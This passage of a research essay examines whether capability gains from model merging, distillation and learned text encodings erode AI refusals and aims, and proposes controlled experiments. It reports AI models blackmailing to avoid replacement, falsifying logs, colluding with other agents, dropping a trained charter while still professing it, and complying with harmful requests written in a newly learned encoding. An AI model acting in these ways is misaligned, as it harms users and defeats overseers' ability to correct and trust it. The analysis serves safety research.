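where J is the weight update of the jointly trained oracle, and A and B are the updates of the other two. On Qwen3-8B, the best choice reproduced only 37% of J's squared length. The rest of J lies in directions that no weighted sum of A and B can reach. Composition can sometimes create an ability that neither parent had, as CALM did with its coded sums, but that is a long way from mastering a field of science.

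Most of the recipients are open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, and it isn't clear which way this biases the results. *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that larger models can undergo larger random weight changes before their refusals fail, so results from small models may overstate how fragile refusals are. But a larger model might also learn a new skill more thoroughly, which could make any damage worse.

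Soares's claim is about a model's aims, and a model can refuse harmful requests without having good aims. It may, for example, have learned to begin certain answers with an apology. When Zhou and Rodolà diluted the medical adapter on Qwen with 40% of a harmless one, the model kept 37% of its bad medical advice but only 10% of its broader misalignment. If good behaviour fades in the same order, a merge could weaken a model's general good conduct but leave the refusals that its developers specifically trained, and a refusal test would miss the change. This is only an analogy, since Zhou and Rodolà studied bad behaviour.

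The largest gap is that none of these studies gives a composite the ability to plan around its training, or tests for that ability. The AI that Byrnes worries about would keep creating new options for itself, whereas in a merge the researcher picks the new skill and then asks the model the same harmful questions as before.

### An experiment to separate the causes

A better experiment would start from one safety-trained recipient and mix several different things into it:

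| Mixed into the recipient | Adds the skill? | Has safety training? | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled donor without safety training | Yes | No | The usual merge |
| Equally skilled donor with safety training | Yes | Yes | Whether the missing safety training causes the loss |
| The recipient's own pretrained model | No | No | Dilution alone |
| Random weight change of equal size | No | Not applicable | Disturbance of the weights alone |
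| Skill-free fine-tune of the recipient | No | Inherited | Further training alone |

Write the recipient as P + S again, the donor without safety training as P + K, and the donor with it as P + K + S′, where S′ is its own safety update. Linear averaging with a share λ then gives

- without safety training: P + (1 − λ)S + λK
- with safety training: P + (1 − λ)S + λK + λS′
- pretrained model: P + (1 − λ)S

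The two skilled merges differ only by λS′, so comparing them shows what the donor's safety training contributes. The merge with the pretrained model differs from the usual merge only in lacking λK, so comparing those two shows what the skill contributes. In practice, K won't be identical in the two donors, because safety training changes some of the same weights. So the researcher would have to choose saved versions of the donors that score equally on the skill.

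#### The random change

For each weight matrix, the researcher draws a list of random numbers r and scales it to the length of the donor's task vector τ in that matrix:

random change = r × (‖τ‖ ÷ ‖r‖)

If τ has length 3 and r has length 6, scaling r to the length of τ halves every number in r. Zhou and Rodolà matched their random adapters to the real ones in much the same way.

Earlier work suggests that this change would usually do little. Peng and colleagues added random changes to four chat models, up to half the length of each layer's own weights. Refusals held up within a region around the original model, which they call the "safety basin", but failed almost completely a short distance beyond it. General ability declined gradually. Fine-tuning usually moves weights much less than this, so a random change as small as fine-tuning's would probably stay inside the basin.

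But *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) found that adding noise to the weights or storing them with less precision consistently raised harmful compliance in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one of the models Peng and colleagues had tested. Differences in the amount of noise and the test prompts could explain the disagreement, and Peng and colleagues only searched the answers to 80 prompts for refusal phrases. The researcher should measure the effect of the random change on each recipient rather than assume it is harmless.

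If the random change has no effect, this rules out only the size of the donor's update as the cause. *AsFT* (2025) reports that a model stays safe when its weights move far in the direction that alignment training moved them, but quickly becomes unsafe when they move in certain harmful directions. A random change to billions of weights is very unlikely to point in one of those harmful directions.

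#### The skill-free fine-tune

This control should resemble the skill training in everything except what it teaches. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) does this for harmful fine-tuning by pairing nearly every harmful dataset with one that has the same prompts, subject and format and differs only in its answers. For a maths skill, the researcher could fine-tune the recipient on problems it already solves, with solutions laid out like the donor's.

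The layout matters because harmless data can weaken refusals too. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes earlier work in which examples with lists, bullet points or mathematical formats tended to do the most damage. A maths donor might therefore lose refusals because of how its solutions are formatted. Ma and colleagues' Qwen merges include a rough version of this comparison. The adapter trained on general instructions raised harmful compliance by eight points, while the maths adapter didn't raise it.

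One training run per control isn't enough. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, a Ministral model fine-tuned on secure code, which should have been harmless, shifted by 0.275 on the study's measure of bad behaviour, while no other control shifted by more than 0.090. A researcher who had run only that control would have misjudged the controls as a group.

#### Proof of skill and the range of coefficients

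Tests on new questions, in more than one answer format, have to show that the composite gained the skill. They are needed because fine-tuning on another model's reasoning can lower a model's ability, as *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* found. A loss of ability can also be mistaken for safety. *Panacea* (2025) reports that purely random weight changes restored refusals in models that harmful fine-tuning had damaged, but made the models worse at their tasks.

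The safety tests should include harmful requests that, before the merge, the recipient lacked the skill to answer well, since these test whether the old refusals extend to the new ability. The tests should also include adaptive prompts, and the researcher must search for new ones on every composite. Peng and colleagues found that attack prompts made for one model often stop working after a slight change to its weights, so reusing old prompts would make the composites look safer than they are.

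The researcher would then vary λ from 0 to 1 and plot harmful compliance against the skill gained rather than against λ, because the same λ can add different amounts of skill with different donors. It helps to decide in advance which merges count as useful. Zhou and Rodolà required the merged model to keep at least half of the trained behaviour on average, which limited λ to between 0.1 and 0.3. They reported results both for this range and for all the values they tried. A sudden collapse of refusals at some λ wouldn't by itself support Soares's argument, since Peng and colleagues saw the same kind of collapse with random changes.

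Ma and colleagues came closest to this design, with a harmless and a harmful donor, five coefficients, and skill scores next to the safety scores. They didn't include a random change or a pair of equally skilled donors. Their sample of three recipients was also too small for prediction. When they used the geometry of the weight changes to predict how much each merge would raise adaptive compliance on a recipient left out of the calculation, they did no better than chance. Finding a result that generalises would take many more recipients.

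### What the results would mean for each side

| Result | Likely cause | For Soares's side | For Pope's side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals fall with the donor without safety training and with the pretrained model, but hold with the safety-trained donor | Missing safety training | No support, because the skill did no damage | Some support, because skill and alignment combine well when the donor has both |
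| Refusals fall about as much with the skill-free fine-tune as with the skilled donors | Further training of any kind | Support for the claim that alignment is shallow, but not for the claim that capability breaks it | A practical problem, which retraining might solve |
| Refusals fall about as much with the random change | Fragile weights | Little either way | Little either way |
| Refusals fall with both skilled donors and hold in every control, and the loss grows with the skill | The skill itself | The best support that composition could give | A serious problem |
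| Refusals hold throughout | No damage found | Little cost, because Soares expects good scores before the turn | Support, up to the size of gain tested |

In practice, the loss would probably have several causes. The existing merge results mostly fit the first row. The distillation results fit the second row better, because Budathoki and colleagues' student models refused less often after harmless training, with or without a teacher.

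### Alignment first, then capability

OpenAI's midtraining study avoids some of these problems because it doesn't merge anything. Midtraining is a stage between pretraining and the training that turns a model into an assistant. OpenAI trained three versions of one model, one on documents about well-behaved AIs, one on documents about badly behaved AIs and one on neither. After the same reasoning training, all three were about equally good at hard science questions and competitive programming, so a difference in skill can't explain a difference in behaviour.

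The documents came from *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which had tested the same idea on less capable models. OpenAI reports that on that paper's multiple-choice questions about AI conduct, the earlier models chose the better action about 60% of the time when trained on the bad examples and about 75% when trained on the good ones. OpenAI's versions all scored much higher, with a smaller gap between them. The gap was smaller still on textbook questions, which were slightly less like the documents.

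In conversation, models trained on the two sets of documents differed clearly on only two tests. The version trained on good examples was less willing to blackmail someone who threatened to replace it, and the version trained on bad examples did better on hard choices about human wellbeing. When the models acted as agents, their average scores were similar, but they differed on some tests. The good-example version did best on tests of whether a model would falsify logs or collude with other agents, and worst on one about checking long documents.

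Further reinforcement learning had more effect than the documents, although it rewarded only things like correct maths and working code. Scores improved as this training went on in every conversation test except blackmail. OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind may have made alignment more prominent in the model's thinking, so that it learned good behaviour more easily later. They may also have made the model better at noticing that it was being tested, in which case some of the improvement isn't real.

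This is weak evidence for Soares's view, because the alignment that faded was already weak. The model was trained on stories about good conduct but had no safety training, and OpenAI notes that other documents, or more of them, might have worked better. Anthropic, for example, has proposed midtraining on documents that explain a developer's rules for its model and the reasons for them, followed by ordinary alignment training. The timing may matter less, since in *Alignment Pretraining* the finished models misbehaved 13.2% of the time when the good examples ran through all of pretraining and 15.2% when they came only in the last 1%.

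#### How little it takes to override

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, looked more closely at how such training fails. They invented a shipping business in which a model assigns crews to trade routes. They midtrained one version of GLM-4.5-Air (about 110 billion parameters) on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules, and another on text about dispatchers who maximise profit. They then fine-tuned both versions on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the profit motive led to the same choice. When the charter and the profit motive later conflicted, the first version followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose profit 92% of the time.

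Next they changed 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) to contradict the midtraining. The charter model then followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the profit model chose profit 46% of the time. In conversation, the charter model still knew the rules and endorsed them about as often as before. Asking it about its values would therefore have missed the change, which is a good reason not to use refusals in chat to measure a model's aims.

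Reinforcement learning made the model follow the charter less, even though no training examples contradicted the charter. The team midtrained a pretrained Gemma model and added the resulting weight change to the public chat version, much as one adds an alignment vector. After supervised fine-tuning, this model followed the charter 34 points more often than a control. After reinforcement learning on the same ambiguous task, without written reasoning, the difference was 8 points, and both models mostly chose profit. In a version that reasoned in writing, the model often considered the charter's rules, sometimes quoting them word for word, but still chose profit.

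This result is closer to Soares's argument than most merge results are. The task rewarded correct choices, and either motive was enough to get them right, so the reward did nothing to keep the model following the charter. But the model was learning a narrow job rather than becoming much more capable, and the contradictory 2% of examples directly taught it a different aim, which a merge with a maths specialist doesn't do.

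### Competence without refusals

*LLM Alignment--Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations* tested whether models still refuse harmful requests written in a form of text they have just learned to read. The researchers rewrote prompts with a fixed, reversible rule that changed how the text looked but not what it meant. They taught models to read and write in the new form, then tested them in both the original and new forms on 100 questions from each ability test and 100 harmful requests.

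The training data contained only harmless examples for the first row of this table, and about a tenth of the examples were harmful for the other rows. All figures are percentages, given first for ordinary text and then for the new form.

| Model | School maths | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, harmless examples only | 67.0 → 64.3 | 1.7 → 40.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 63.3 → 64.3 | 3.7 → 67.7 |
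| Gemma-7B | 54.7 → 55.3 | 18.7 → 69.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.0 → 4.7 | 3.7 → 67.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 52.7 → 54.0 | 80.3 → 78.0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 83.0 → 88.0 | 13.3 → 74.3 |

The first row is the most informative because its training included no harmful examples, which could have taught the models in the other rows to comply. After this training, Llama answered 40% of the harmful requests in the new form and almost none in ordinary text, while its maths scores were nearly the same in both forms. Before the training, Llama couldn't use the new form, so it scored zero there on both the maths and harmful-request tests.

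The effect also appears in models larger than the small open ones, and it doesn't require changing the weights. Two commercial models learned the new form from examples in the prompt alone. Gemini 3 Flash's harmful compliance rose from 2.3% to 43.0%, though it lost no more than 7.3 points on any ability test. Claude 4 Sonnet's rose from 0% to 12.0%. The effect extends beyond refusals. Gemini sided with a mistaken user 68.7% of the time in the new form, compared with 52.0% in ordinary text, and GPT-4.1 mini's stereotyped answers rose from 7.3% to 28.7%.

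Exceptions include Mistral, which had few refusals to lose, and Qwen, whose maths collapsed along with its refusals. Corrupting the rewritten text usually lowered ability and harmful compliance together, as one would expect if a model has to understand a request before it can comply. With one kind of corruption, though, Llama still answered 36% of the harmful requests after its maths score had reached zero.

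Of all the experiments here, this one looks most like capabilities generalising further than alignment. But the models only learned to use their existing maths ability in a new form, so their capability didn't jump. A simpler explanation than a deep difference between capability and alignment is that the harmless training examples showed the model how to be helpful in the new form but never how to refuse. Adding a few refusals on one subject and testing whether the model then refuses on others would help to tell these explanations apart.

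The two sides would probably disagree about what that control means. Someone who agrees with Pope could say that a developer who teaches a model a new form of input will also teach it to refuse harmful requests in that form. Someone who agrees with Soares could answer that after a real jump, the AI finds the new forms by itself, and nobody knows in time which refusals to add.

### Whether composition exaggerates or understates the loss

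An optimist can argue that these experiments exaggerate the danger because they combine models crudely. Averaging two models removes part of the safety update, many donor models never had safety training, and nobody repeats that training afterwards. Without those faults, refusals often survive. Vishnubhotla and colleagues' adapters raised test scores by 15 to 54 points and hardly increased compliance with harmful requests. Developers can also train for alignment alongside capability. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* reports that the resulting improvements extended beyond the subjects used in training and held up under adversarial pressure.

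This is a good answer to most of the merging results. It works less well for distillation, where some student models still lose many of their refusals even with harmless data and safety-trained teachers. It also assumes that people will still be able to notice the damage and retrain the model, which is part of what the two sides dispute.

A pessimist can argue that composition experiments understate the danger because the capability jump is so small. A chat model that has gained some maths faces the same choices as before, so its old training still covers them. On this view, a composite should keep its refusals whether or not the pessimist is right about larger jumps. Byrnes doubts that any amount of testing before release could give high confidence about an AI that keeps learning by itself. He compares this to humanity's future, which he is still very uncertain about despite having seen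 a great deal of human behaviour.

That reply also applies when refusals fail. If small jumps reveal little, a pessimist can't dismiss the harmless maths merges and still cite the harmful biomedical ones as an early warning.

Researchers could test both replies more easily by varying the size of the jump. They could take donors from early, middle and late in the same skill training, scale their weight changes to the same length, and check whether larger gains in skill lead to a greater loss of refusals. If the loss rose steadily with skill, the pessimists would have a trend to cite, while a constant loss over a wide range would favour the optimists but couldn't rule out a threshold at larger jumps. Byrnes himself thinks the transition will more likely be gradual than happen within a single training run, so researchers may be able to measure larger jumps before the one he fears.
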